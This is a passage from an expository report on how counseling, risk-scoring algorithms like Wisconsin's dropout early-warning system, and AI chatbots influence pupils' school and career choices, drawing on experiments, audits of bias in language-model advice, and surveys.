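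The program ran through seventh and eighth grade. Counselors trained in psychology held 13 meetings, some with individual pupils, some with groups and two with parents. In one exercise, pupils listed jobs that interested them and sorted the skills each job needed into those they had and those they still had to develop. Most pupils also got lessons in how to study, because the sponsors thought it would be wrong to encourage ambitious plans without helping pupils carry them out. The counselors aimed to make pupils aware of their options and abilities, and did not push everybody towards harder schools.

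| Outcome | Boys without the program | Estimated change for boys | Girls without the program | Estimated change for girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a technical or academic school | 67.4% | +8.0 points | 82.4% | +0.9 points |
| Teachers recommended one | 37.1% | +17.1 points | 57.8% | +7.4 points |
| Repeated seventh or eighth grade | 8.5% | −3.7 points | 2.9% | +0.9 points |

The program closed the gap between immigrant boys and Italian boys with the same sixth-grade scores. Immigrant girls already made choices similar to those of Italian girls, and none of the changes for girls in the table is statistically significant.

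Teachers' recommendations changed even more than the boys' choices. Carlana and colleagues argue that teachers were responding to real progress, because the boys' aspirations and test scores rose and the girls' did not. If teachers had simply favored anyone in the program, they should have raised their recommendations for girls just as much. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimated change in recommendations for girls isn't zero, and chance could account for the 10-point difference between boys and girls. The counselors also met the teachers towards the end of the program to discuss each pupil's plans, so they may have influenced some recommendations directly.

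The table also shows that many pupils ignored discouraging advice. Teachers recommended a technical or academic school to 37 percent of the boys without the program, yet 67 percent went to one. So at least 30 percent of these boys must have chosen a harder school than their teachers recommended.

Carlana and colleagues estimated how much each channel contributed to the boys' change. Higher aspirations accounted for about 3.6 of the 9.1 points in the unadjusted estimate, and teachers' recommendations for about 3.3. This breakdown relies on strong assumptions, because the researchers did not assign aspirations or recommendations at random. Extra tutoring seems to have mattered less, since pupils who scored just under 65 on the sixth-grade test attended about five more study lessons than those who scored just above it but made similar choices.

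Over the next two years, pupils from the program were no more likely than the comparison group to fail a year, drop out or change schools, even though more of them attended demanding schools. Their teachers could reasonably have worried that the boys would fail at harder schools, and without the program they would not have found out otherwise. The study ends too early to show whether more of the program's pupils reached university.

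The advice also spread. Immigrant girls who were not in the program but had a classmate in it became 9 percentage points more likely to choose a technical or academic school, from a base of 42 percent. Italian classmates' choices did not change.

### Job forecasts on a Dutch guidance platform

The Italian program needed many hours of skilled work for each pupil. De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2024), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, tested something much cheaper and closer to software advice. Their experiment covered 28,267 pupils at 243 Dutch schools who used an online careers platform called Qompas in class. Most were aged 13 to 16 and in the pre-vocational track.

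Pupils first answered 90 questions, and the platform showed them the 20 occupations out of 353 that best fit their answers. They picked five, ranked them, and guessed the hourly wage and job opportunities in each. At randomly chosen schools, the platform then showed pupils a research center's forecast of job opportunities over the next six years, and at some of these schools it also showed typical wages. Pupils at the other schools saw neither. Everyone watched a short video about work and could then revise their answers.

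Most pupils had been too optimistic, especially about their favorites. On a five-step scale of job opportunities, they overestimated their first choice by almost one step more than their fifth. For hourly wages, the difference was about €1.50. The information made their beliefs more accurate. Among pupils who saw it in their final year, beliefs about job opportunities were still more accurate up to seven months later, but beliefs about wages were not. Whether the forecast came from the center or a named researcher made no difference, nor did the researcher's seniority or sex.

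Pupils' choices changed much less than their beliefs. About 5.5 percent of pupils who did not see the information changed their favorite occupation during the session, compared with 6.4 to 7.7 percent of those who did. Those who switched after seeing it tended to move to jobs with better prospects.

For some pupils, the information about another occupation's prospects was better news, relative to what they had expected, than the information about their favorite's. Government records showed that these pupils were later less likely to choose the school subjects that went with the favorite. On average, though, the information did not change whether pupils who went on to vocational college chose a program linked to their original favorite.

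Pupils who had the information were slightly more likely to go on to vocational college at some point (90 to 92 percent, compared with about 89 percent of those without it). This was unexpected, because the forecasts were mostly bad news about vocational jobs. De Koning and colleagues suggest that pupils may have preferred a modest but more certain prospect. However, the difference is close to what chance could produce, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it may well not be real.

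Two problems make the later results less certain. The researchers could match only 56 percent of pupils to government records. They also had to drop pupils who had picked only occupations with reasonable or worse prospects, because a programming error showed the forecasts to those in the control group when offering them alternatives. That removed more than a third of pupils, including many with the most reason to change their minds, so the experiment may understate the information's effect.

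The experiment also did not test the shortlist, which was probably the strongest advice on the platform. At every school, the software cut 353 occupations to 20 before it showed the forecasts. A girl whose answers left nursing off her list would never have seen nursing's prospects. Measuring the shortlist's effect would require showing different lists to similar pupils.

### How far advice alone can go

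Counselors in Massachusetts and Italy did more than advise, so the results there don't show that advice alone can change pupils' lives. In Massachusetts they also arranged courses, wrote letters of recommendation and obtained exam fee waivers, and most of the Italian pupils had tutoring. The Dutch forecasts and the New York emails about high schools, which came closest to advice alone, had small effects.

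Still, paperwork can't easily explain why pupils end up at colleges like their counselor's, or why the boys' aspirations rose in Italy. Most likely, advice repeated over months by someone a pupil knows can change the choices of a minority who are undecided or badly informed. A single message changes fewer choices, and most pupils do what they would have done anyway.

The evidence that advice broadens the options pupils consider is stronger than the evidence that it narrows them, partly because researchers avoid testing discouragement for ethical reasons, as in the Pygmalion experiment. The Massachusetts estimates do cover weak counselors as well as strong ones. A pupil with a below-average counselor is less likely to graduate than a similar pupil with an average one, but the estimates can't show whether a weak counselor is worse than none.

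Aiming higher lowered some pupils' later wages in the Dutch tracking study. The Italian counselors avoided pushing every pupil to aim higher, and their program changed the choices of boys, who had a gap to close, far more than those of girls.

### How little counseling most pupils get

American pupils get little of this attention. Mulhern's 2019 version of *Beyond Teachers* cites official data for 2017 showing one counselor for every 237 secondary pupils, and a survey that put the average high school caseload at 286. The official figure may be too low because it includes some counselors who do other work.

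In the 2018 survey, counselors spent 30 percent of their time on college admissions, 20 percent on choosing and scheduling courses, and 6 percent on careers and jobs. At those rates, a counselor with 286 pupils who works 1,350 hours a year would have about 85 minutes a year per pupil for college admissions, including the letters and forms, and 17 minutes for careers. Pupils in their last year presumably get most of the college time, so a 14-year-old who is deciding whether to drop physics may get almost none.

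Hiring more counselors seems to help somewhat, but studies disagree about how much. *School Counselors and Student Outcomes in High School* (Goldhaber and Cowan, 2016) found little evidence that staffing levels affect pupils' results. Mulhern's largest estimate was that 100 more pupils per counselor lowered the graduation rate by 1.1 points. *Expanding School Counseling* (Sparks and Mulhern, 2024) studied a larger change in California, where state funding cut the number of pupils per counselor by more than 150. Graduation and public college enrollment rose, with the largest enrollment gains in poor and rural schools.

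For many pupils, the realistic alternative to an AI adviser is a few minutes a year with a busy counselor. Software can offer more time than that, though it can't sign a fee waiver or persuade a teacher to reconsider a pupil. And if millions of pupils use the same program, any bias in its advice pushes them all in the same direction. A counselor's bias toward her old college affects only about 250 pupils, and her colleague may favor a different college.

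## What happened when schools scored pupils by risk

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) ran the Dropout Early Warning System, software that predicted whether middle-grade pupils would finish high school on time. It scored about 225,000 pupils in roughly 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015). It is probably the longest real test of machine predictions about minors.

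The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* explains why the state wanted the algorithm. In 2022, 94 percent of white pupils graduated on time, compared with 82 percent of Hispanic and 71 percent of Black pupils. In 2011, the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor instead cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million, and DPI turned to predicting which pupils might drop out.

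### From school records to a color

The software used more than 40 facts about each pupil and the pupil's school (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*). They included attendance, suspensions, changes of school, state test scores, disability, race, sex and whether the family was poor enough for subsidized lunches. They also included facts about the pupil's year group, such as its size and average scores. DPI trained new models every year on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. An eighth-grader's score in 2020–21 therefore depended on what had happened to pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

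The score ran from 0 to 100. A score of 60 was supposed to mean that 60 percent of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time, according to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The software gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and compared that range with a threshold of 78.5. A score of 74 meant high risk because the top of its range, 77, was below the threshold. A score of 77 meant moderate risk because its range included 78.5, and a score of 83 meant low risk. Staff saw these categories as red, yellow and green beside each pupil's name. About 11 percent of pupils were red and 6 percent yellow.

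School and district staff could look up the results online. The main users were high school counselors, who used the colors to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Pupils seem to have known little about the system, since those whom The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that it existed. Any effect on pupils must therefore have come mostly through adults.

DPI advised schools to deal with pupils marked red first but did not require it, and let schools choose what help to give. It called the score a starting point for inquiry, published a guide and organized some training. Even so, many educators told The Markup that they had learned little about how to interpret the predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, a district superintendent. The guide did not mention that race, sex and family income were important inputs. In Racine,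 middle schools once used the predictions to choose pupils for an anti-violence program, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom.

It is also unclear how many schools used the scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. A district could download every score in one visit, so a login doesn't show that anyone acted on them. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38 percent of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions.

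### False alarms and the pupils' reactions

The Markup found that when the software predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Much of this error rate follows from the threshold DPI chose. A pupil with a 74 percent chance of graduating on time was labelled red, and about three in four such pupils should do so even if the score is exactly right. A warning would also count as wrong if it led to help that got the pupil to graduate on time.

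Perdomo and colleagues also found that pupils graduated more often than their scores implied, although the scores ranked pupils well. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97 percent for pupils rated green, 83 percent for yellow and just under 70 percent for red. In a randomly chosen pair of one graduate and one non-graduate, the graduate had the higher score about 80 percent of the time.

The two sources seem to disagree about how the software's accuracy varied by race. The Markup reported that the software was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-white pupils. White pupils with a score of about 35 and non-white pupils with a score of about 60 both had an 80 percent graduation rate. A school that helped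 the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

Both findings can be true if they count different pupils. Suppose the software marks 300 of 1,000 Black pupils red, and 200 of them graduate, along with 600 of the other 700. It marks 50 of 1,000 white pupils red, and 40 of them graduate, along with 910 of the other 950. The red label is then wrong for 67 percent of the Black pupils who get it, compared with 80 percent of the white pupils who do. But 25 percent of the Black graduates were marked red, compared with 4 percent of the white graduates. If red labels discourage pupils or lower teachers' expectations, the second comparison matters more, because it shows which group's graduates were needlessly labeled more often. If the labels bring useful help, a pupil may be better off with one.

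The pupils mostly expected harm. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a school in Kenosha, said the system made pupils of color feel "like they automatically have less." In a later article for The Markup, two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, said they were shocked that the state used race to predict their future. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage pupils who were already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use the information to improve schools like those she had attended in the north of Milwaukee.

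These pupils learned about the system from a reporter, so their reactions show how pupils might respond to a label, not how the labels had affected them. Townsend also described a counselor who would not recommend Advanced Placement courses to her because her grades had slipped. Townsend took two with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and enjoyed them. The software probably had no part in the counselor's advice, because Cudahy's staff had told The Markup they didn't use the predictions.

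A DPI spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, replied that the analysis was not racist and was "math that reflects our systems." She also said The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood the system, but did not explain how.

### Pupils just above and just below the cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues had records for about 215,000 pupils who were in eighth grade from 2013–14 onwards and whose graduation results were known by 2021. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just on either side of the line between the colors. With a margin of 3 points, a pupil who scored 75.4 was red and one who scored 75.6 was yellow. The two were almost identical, except that the school was supposed to deal with the red one sooner.

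They fitted this equation to pupils near the line:

Y = α + τD + γ(u − 78.5) + βD(u − 78.5)

Y is 1 for a pupil who graduated on time and 0 for anyone else, u is the score plus its margin of error, and D is 1 for a red label. The terms with γ and β allow the graduation rate to rise with the score at a different slope on each side of the line, and τ is the jump in the graduation rate at the line. τ would be negative if the label discouraged pupils and positive if it brought them effective help.

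The estimated effect of a red label rather than a yellow one on the graduation rate was +4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to +11.6), based on 1,888 pupils within one point of the line between the two labels. Among 1,000 pupils at the line, that means about 48 more graduates, but the data are also compatible with 20 fewer or 116 more. For a yellow label rather than a green one, the estimate was +2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1).

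The comparison looks sound, because scores did not bunch on one side of the line and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, family incomes and racial backgrounds. The size of the effect is less dependable. The estimate for a red label fell to +2.4 when the researchers included pupils up to two points from the line, and rose to +5.7 when they included only those within half a point. The intervals for all three estimates included zero.

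In a second test, the researchers checked whether adding the scores to everything else known about a pupil improved predictions of graduation. It didn't, which is what we would expect if the scores had no influence. But the software calculated the scores from those same facts, so the test had little independent variation to use.

The Markup, which had seen prepublication findings, reported that the labels had no effect on graduation. The September 2023 version of the paper supports only the weaker claim that they may have had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues published the study in June 2025.

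### How much harm the result rules out

The result is evidence against large self-fulfilling harm from a red label. If the label had lowered graduation by 5 points among pupils near the line, an estimate of +4.8 would have been very unlikely. The label could still have lowered graduation by a point or two.

This result applies only to borderline pupils, who were fairly likely to graduate. The software gave some pupils scores of 30 or 40, and a counselor might give up on one of them more readily than on a pupil who scored 75. The comparison also can't detect harm from being scored at all, because pupils on both sides of the line had scores and colors. Staff could also see the number, and anyone who paid attention to it would have treated 75.4 and 75.6 alike.

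Harm to particular groups is harder to rule out because there were fewer pupils in each. For girls, the estimated effect was about zero, with an interval from −10 to +10 points. For non-white pupils, it was +1.8 points, with an interval from −7 to +10.7. The researchers also measured only on-time graduation. A counselor who steered a red pupil into easier courses might have made a diploma more likely but an engineering degree less likely, and the results would have shown only the gain in graduation.

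The estimate is an average over districts that looked at the scores, whatever they did next. If some schools used red labels to assign tutors and others to lower their expectations, the gains and losses would partly cancel.

### The school predicted almost as much as the pupil

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the year group's test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. They then tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11 percent whom the full model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time. The figure was 68 percent for the model trained only on surroundings.

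The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, who made up 39 of every 100 pupils it selected, compared with 32. The researchers argue that this does not change how many pupils a school can help. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 100 pupils from either group produces about five more graduates. It would be wasted only on pupils who are almost certain to graduate anyway, and neither group contains many of those.

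The argument depends on help working equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. The pupils chosen based on their surroundings had better attendance and test scores, so the researchers think they may be easier to help. But a model that uses only surroundings overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 percent of pupils fell outside that model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance.

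Facts about the school were so informative because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Most pupils at the same school had nearly the same predicted chance, even from the model that used their own marks and attendance. Five of more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that the finding may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

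A counselor who sees "74" beside a boy's name may take it as a judgment of his ability or effort, when it may mostly reflect the school he attended. Scoring the whole school instead would give teachers no label to remember for any one pupil. It would also help identify schoolwide remedies, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that school-level predictions were a "much more actionable" way to improve graduation.

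Wisconsin DPI withdrew the system's scores on October 12, 2023, along with those of a sister system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In its letter to districts, DPI called this a pause while it looked for tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils, and did not mention the criticism. In August 2026 its website still listed the scores as unavailable and their future as under evaluation.

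### A trial with a procedure for responding

*Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) considered how Wisconsin might combine its scores with a procedure for acting on them, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System. Knowles had developed the Wisconsin model. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* sets out the procedure's seven steps: a school forms a team, runs the software, reviews the warnings, works out their causes, assigns help, checks each pupil's progress and then improves the process. The warnings are based on simple facts about attendance, suspensions, grades and credits.

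*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial of this procedure. In the 2014–15 school year, 37 high schools in three Midwestern states used it, while 36 others continued as before. The trial covered 37,671 pupils in their first or second year of high school.

| Share of pupils after one year | Schools with the procedure | Other schools |
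|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Were suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Both are in the direction one would expect if warnings led to help that kept them from coming true. The fall in absence is the stronger evidence, because teachers decide who fails a course and may pass a pupil whom a team is watching. *First-Year Effects of Early Indicator and Intervention Systems in Oregon* (Sepanik, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared 65 districts that adopted similar systems with districts that spent the same funding on other programs. It found a fall of 3.9 points in chronic absence and no improvement in discipline, credits or test scores. That study is weaker because the districts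 chose their own programs, but the pattern is similar.

It is less clear that the procedure produced the gains. Nearly all the schools carried out the seven steps poorly. They reviewed data no more often than the other schools and offered no more kinds of help, although they were more likely to have a team responsible for pupils at risk. Perhaps making somebody responsible for noticing absences was enough. The trial ended after a year, before anyone could see whether more pupils graduated.

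### An algorithm that placed college students

In Wisconsin and the Midwestern trial, people decided how to respond to a warning. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, studied a prediction that led directly to a placement. The experiment involved 12,526 new students, some well over 25, at seven community colleges in New York State. The colleges normally used a standard test to decide who had to take a remedial course before starting college-level mathematics or English. Remedial courses cost money but don't count towards a degree.

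The researchers built an algorithm that estimated each student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course, using a weighted sum of facts such as high school grades, test scores and years since leaving school. Teachers at each college set the minimum chance a student needed to enter the course, generally at a level that would keep pass rates the same. The computer then randomly assigned each student to be placed by either the algorithm or the test alone, and neither students nor instructors knew which method it had used.

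The algorithm raised the share of students who qualified for college-level English by 32 percentage points and for college-level mathematics by 6.6 points. Pass rates hardly changed. The algorithm also predicted better than the test. Students whom only the algorithm favored had pass rates at least 10 points higher than those whom only the test favored.

Those disagreements also show what the placements did. Whenever the methods disagreed, chance decided whether a student went into the college-level or the remedial course. Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, followed the students for nine terms. The table gives the share who had completed a college-level course in the subject with at least a C:

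| What the two methods recommended | Placed in college-level course | Placed in remedial course |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: algorithm college-level, test remedial | 48% | 39% |
| English: algorithm college-level, test remedial | 55% | 46% |
| Mathematics: algorithm remedial, test college-level | 45% | 40% |
| English: algorithm remedial, test college-level | 45% | 39% |

In every row, the students who went straight into the college-level course did better. The evidence is strong for the first two rows, but the differences in the last two are significant only at the 10 percent level. Kopko and Daniels concluded that access to the course mattered more than the accuracy of the placement.

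The last two rows come close to showing a self-fulfilling prediction directly. The algorithm rated these students as less likely to succeed in the college-level course, and when the college acted on that prediction, fewer of them succeeded. A more accurate algorithm might have moved different students down to the remedial course, but the course would not have been any more useful to them.

The remedial course harmed students mainly by keeping some of them from ever taking college-level mathematics. In the first row, 69 percent of students placed directly in the college-level course took it at some point, compared with 54 percent of those sent to remedial classes. About 70 percent of those who took it in each group completed it. The students who persisted through remedial classes were probably more determined than average, so the similar completion rates don't prove that the classes taught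 them nothing.

The researchers built the algorithm from past records, which included college-level results only for students who had been allowed into college-level courses. Bergman and colleagues found that the missing results nearly doubled the algorithm's prediction error in English but made almost no difference in mathematics.

### Why the response matters more than the score

In New York, the colleges responded to a low prediction by delaying the course, and the prediction tended to come true. In the Midwestern trial, schools were supposed to help students who were flagged, and absence and course failure fell. Wisconsin let each school decide how to respond, and the estimated effect was small, positive and uncertain. The studies also differ in other ways, including the students' ages and the outcomes measured, so comparing them is only suggestive. The New York experiment alone is stronger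 evidence than this comparison, because it gave students with the same predictions different courses.

An accurate score can therefore do harm or good, depending on what people do with it. The red label that got one Wisconsin pupil a tutor could have put another in Racine's separate classroom, where the pupil would presumably have missed ordinary lessons. Schools can at least write down in advance what staff should do after a warning, and check whether they did it. When a chatbot tells a pupil at home that her chances in physics are low, there may be no teacher or counselor to respond, and the effect depends on what she and her family do.

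## What AI advisers recommend and whether young people follow it

Wisconsin's counselors could see the score behind a red label. A pupil who asks a chatbot which careers would suit him usually gets a list of jobs without a score, but the list still depends on a guess about how someone like him will turn out.

### Predictions that nobody states

A chatbot's language model learns which words tend to go together from a vast amount of text, including many descriptions of who does which job. Suppose two boys with the same marks ask for career ideas. One mentions that his father drives a truck, and the other that his father is a surgeon. If the first gets a list of apprenticeships and the second a list of degrees, the chatbot has in effect predicted that each boy will do what boys from families like his usually do. The chatbot doesn't give them a percentage they could question, and they don't see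 each other's lists.

Pupils can prompt such a guess without mentioning their families. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small language models for tips about everyday matters such as food and hobbies. They then examined the models' internal states for inferences about the user's age, sex, race and social class. All three models made inferences based on stereotypes, especially about sex and race, and some inferences persisted even when the user had said otherwise. In one example, a model treated a user as a woman after he discussed clothing design, even though he had introduced himself as a man.

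College advice also changes with the user's apparent background. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) found that "HBCU" (historically Black college or university) was the word that most distinguished the colleges suggested to Black users, while "STEM-focused" was more typical of suggestions for Asian users. Some Black pupils would be glad to hear about HBCUs, so a difference like this isn't always harmful. But a pupil can't easily find out why a college is on the list. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, asking a model whether it has taken the user's identity into account does not get an accurate answer.

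### Memory of earlier chats

Some chatbots save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. This means a pupil doesn't have to explain her plans every time, but an early impression can also affect later advice. For example, a 13-year-old might tell a chatbot after one bad test that she is hopeless at mathematics. If the chatbot saves the remark, it might leave out physics when she asks two years later which courses to take, even though her marks have recovered.

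Tests of chatbot memory suggest that a pupil's old remark could change the course advice she gets later. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that systems retrieved saved memories even when they were irrelevant, and that models gave them more weight than the user's question. Answers to related questions also became more alike. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for a similar fault, in which a saved belief or trait affects the answer to an unrelated question. *Memadapter* (2026) cites work by Bensal and colleagues showing that stored memories may preserve and amplify a user's mistaken beliefs. These tests can't show how often this happens to real pupils.

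A pupil who uses the same chatbot from age 13 to 18 may not get the fresh start that a new teacher offers unless she knows how to delete what it has saved about her.

### How advice could influence later advice

Wisconsin retrained its software every year on recent graduation results, so any effect the scores had on graduation could enter a later model within a few years. The makers of general chatbots seldom learn what happens to their users. They can find out immediately whether a user liked an answer about studying physics, but it may take ten years to find out whether the advice was good.

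The advice could still affect later advice indirectly. If chatbots led fewer girls to choose physics, national statistics would eventually show fewer women in the field. Journalists and careers websites would report the figures, and companies would train new models on those pages. A model that then associated physics with men would be reflecting the statistics correctly. The chatbots' part in this would be hard to detect, because the statistics would also include people who got advice from a teacher or relative, or got none at all.

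AI advice could plausibly make its own predictions come true in this way, but nobody has measured whether it does. China's application planners influence their own predictions more directly, because they rely on past admission cut-offs, which depend partly on where last year's users applied.

### Changing one detail in the request

Researchers can look for a model's unstated predictions by sending it the same request many times with one detail changed, much as others showed counselors identical transcripts with different names. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI this way. The researchers told each model to act as an experienced school counselor and judge invented American pupils. Every description came in 15 versions, one about "a student"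 and the others about, for example, a low-income student, a Hispanic male student or a student from an immigrant family.

The models chose among four answers, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. On one question about college, 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university. In 111 of 756 combinations of group, situation and level of detail, the scores differed significantly from those for the unlabeled student.

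Family income made the biggest difference. When the description contained only the label, the models scored low-income students 0.42 points below the unlabeled student in college counseling and affluent students 0.47 points above. For plans after graduation, the figures were 0.59 below and 0.39 above, a gap of almost one point.

More information made the gaps much smaller. The average gap for the income and class labels fell from 0.31 points with the label alone to 0.08 when the description included average marks and attendance. A pupil who tells a chatbot her marks will probably get fairer advice than one who describes only her circumstances. But her marks may reflect an earlier placement, such as an English exam tier that capped her grade.

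One likely explanation is that the models judged individuals by facts about their group. Poorer Americans are less likely to attend good universities, so a lower score could be a reasonable forecast for a poor pupil if nothing else is known about them. But it would be a bad reason to recommend a weaker college to someone who might do well at a better one.

The models did not always show the same racial differences as human counselors. When given only the label, the models scored Black girls 0.37 points above the unlabeled student in college counseling, whereas the human counselors in the transcript experiment were least likely to recommend Black girls for advanced calculus. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 points below the unlabeled student for gifted programs, and pupils from immigrant families 0.34 below. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that some of the higher scores come from overcorrection in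 training.

The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.2 showed no significant difference from the unlabeled student for 13 of the 14 labels. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between poor and rich pupils, and DeepSeek Reasoner's differences did not shrink when the description included marks. So a company can apparently reduce the problem considerably. The audit doesn't show how these models behave in a real conversation, where a pupil gets several paragraphs and can object.

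### University lists and salary targets

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, tested advice about particular universities. An invented final-year undergraduate asked for three master's programs with a good chance of acceptance. The requests varied by gender, by 40 nationalities and by whether the student's financial background was "high-class", "moderate-class" or "low-class". The researchers scored each university by its place in the QS world ranking. The table converts their average scores back into ranks, counting any university outside the top 1,200 as 1,200th:

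| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44th | 397th | 513th |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116th | 186th | 249th |
| Gemma-7B | 415th | 515th | 539th |

The basic request did not mention marks, so it gave no academic reason to expect that poorer students were less likely to get in. The recommendations may have reflected fees, which a good adviser would also consider. But some famous universities offer scholarships, and a student who doesn't see those universities on the list may never look for a scholarship there.

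Between 52 and 80 percent of the suggestions were in the United States or Britain. Asking for universities within reach of home did not reliably help, and all three models still scored zero on the researchers' measure of coverage of India and Brazil. The models kept suggesting many social-policy programs to women and transgender students, even when the request mentioned a strong engineering record. These models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the results are better evidence of what kind of error to look for than of how large it is now.

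*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) audited the advice newer models give adults negotiating a job offer. The main test sent four models 80,000 requests in which only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with moving higher for men, although no candidate had mentioned children or preferences. A woman who gets this advice can't see what the model would have told a man, so the advice may seem well suited to her.

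Asking a model to decide rather than advise can reverse the direction of the bias. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four open models choose whom to admit to college from 30,000 invented applicants. The models favored poorer applicants over richer ones with the same academic record, and did so more strongly when they had to explain the decision. One of the four, Llama 3.1, was also in the university audit, where it suggested lower-ranked universities to poorer students. Perhaps it gives applicants credit for overcoming poverty when it selects them, but treats poverty as a limit on what they can afford when it advises them. Whatever the reason, a company that tests its model only on admission decisions could miss a bias in its advice.

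### GPT-4 and Berkeley's advisers

An audit of differences between groups doesn't measure whether the advice is good. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, compared GPT-4's advice on choosing a major with that of 25 university advisers. They surveyed 33 first- and second-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, who had not yet chosen a major, about their favorite and least favorite classes, interests and career ideas. GPT-4 recommended one of 111 majors for each student and explained why, and the advisers made their own recommendations from the same answers.

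The advisers agreed with GPT-4's choice of major 33 percent of the time, whereas a major picked at random would match about once in 111 tries. The other two-thirds were not necessarily mistakes, since several majors can suit the same student and two human advisers might well disagree. The advisers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and its answers to students' questions 3.8. Their main complaint was that it did not ask follow-up questions, which an adviser would use to find out, for instance, whether a student disliked chemistry or only the chemistry teacher.

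Advisers who saw GPT-4's recommendation before making their own agreed with it more often, but the study was small and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers deliberately did not show GPT-4's recommendations to the students, so the study did not test whether the students would have followed them.

### What pupils say AI changed

The best-known figures on influence come from the education company EAB. Its survey of more than 5,000 American high school pupils is the one that found use of AI rising to 46 percent during 2025. The 18 percent in the table comes from EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), and the other figures from Prothero (2026), in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*:

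| Change that pupils credited to AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Discovered a college they had not known about | Nearly half |
| Became more interested in a particular college | A third |
| Stopped considering a particular major | A quarter |
| Removed a college from their list | 18% |
| Began considering a new major | 17% |

These shares probably describe only the pupils who used AI, because otherwise nearly every user would have had to discover a new college. On that reading, about one in nine of all pupils surveyed dropped a major because of something AI told them.

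AI seems to have widened pupils' choice of colleges, since many more pupils discovered a college than removed one. But more pupils dropped a major than added one. Dropping a major can be reasonable, as when a girl gives up on architecture after learning how long the training takes. But it matters more than dropping a college, because the pupil may also drop the school courses that lead to that major.

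Pupils reported all of this themselves. A boy who says a chatbot put him off nursing might have changed his mind the following week after talking to his aunt, or might never have applied anyway. EAB did not compare the pupils' answers with those of similar pupils who had no access to AI.

Many pupils are also wary of the advice. In the same survey, 37 percent described themselves as skeptical of AI, more than chose any other description. Insight Into Academia's *How AI Is Reshaping College Recruitment* describes an earlier EAB survey in which chatbots were the least trusted source of college information.

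Parents use AI too, though accounts of one EAB survey of 2,500 parents differ on how many. EAB (2026) reported that 57 percent had used it to evaluate colleges, while *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026) reported about a third. Only 11 percent of parents named AI tools among the most helpful sources, compared with 53 percent for colleges' in-person events.

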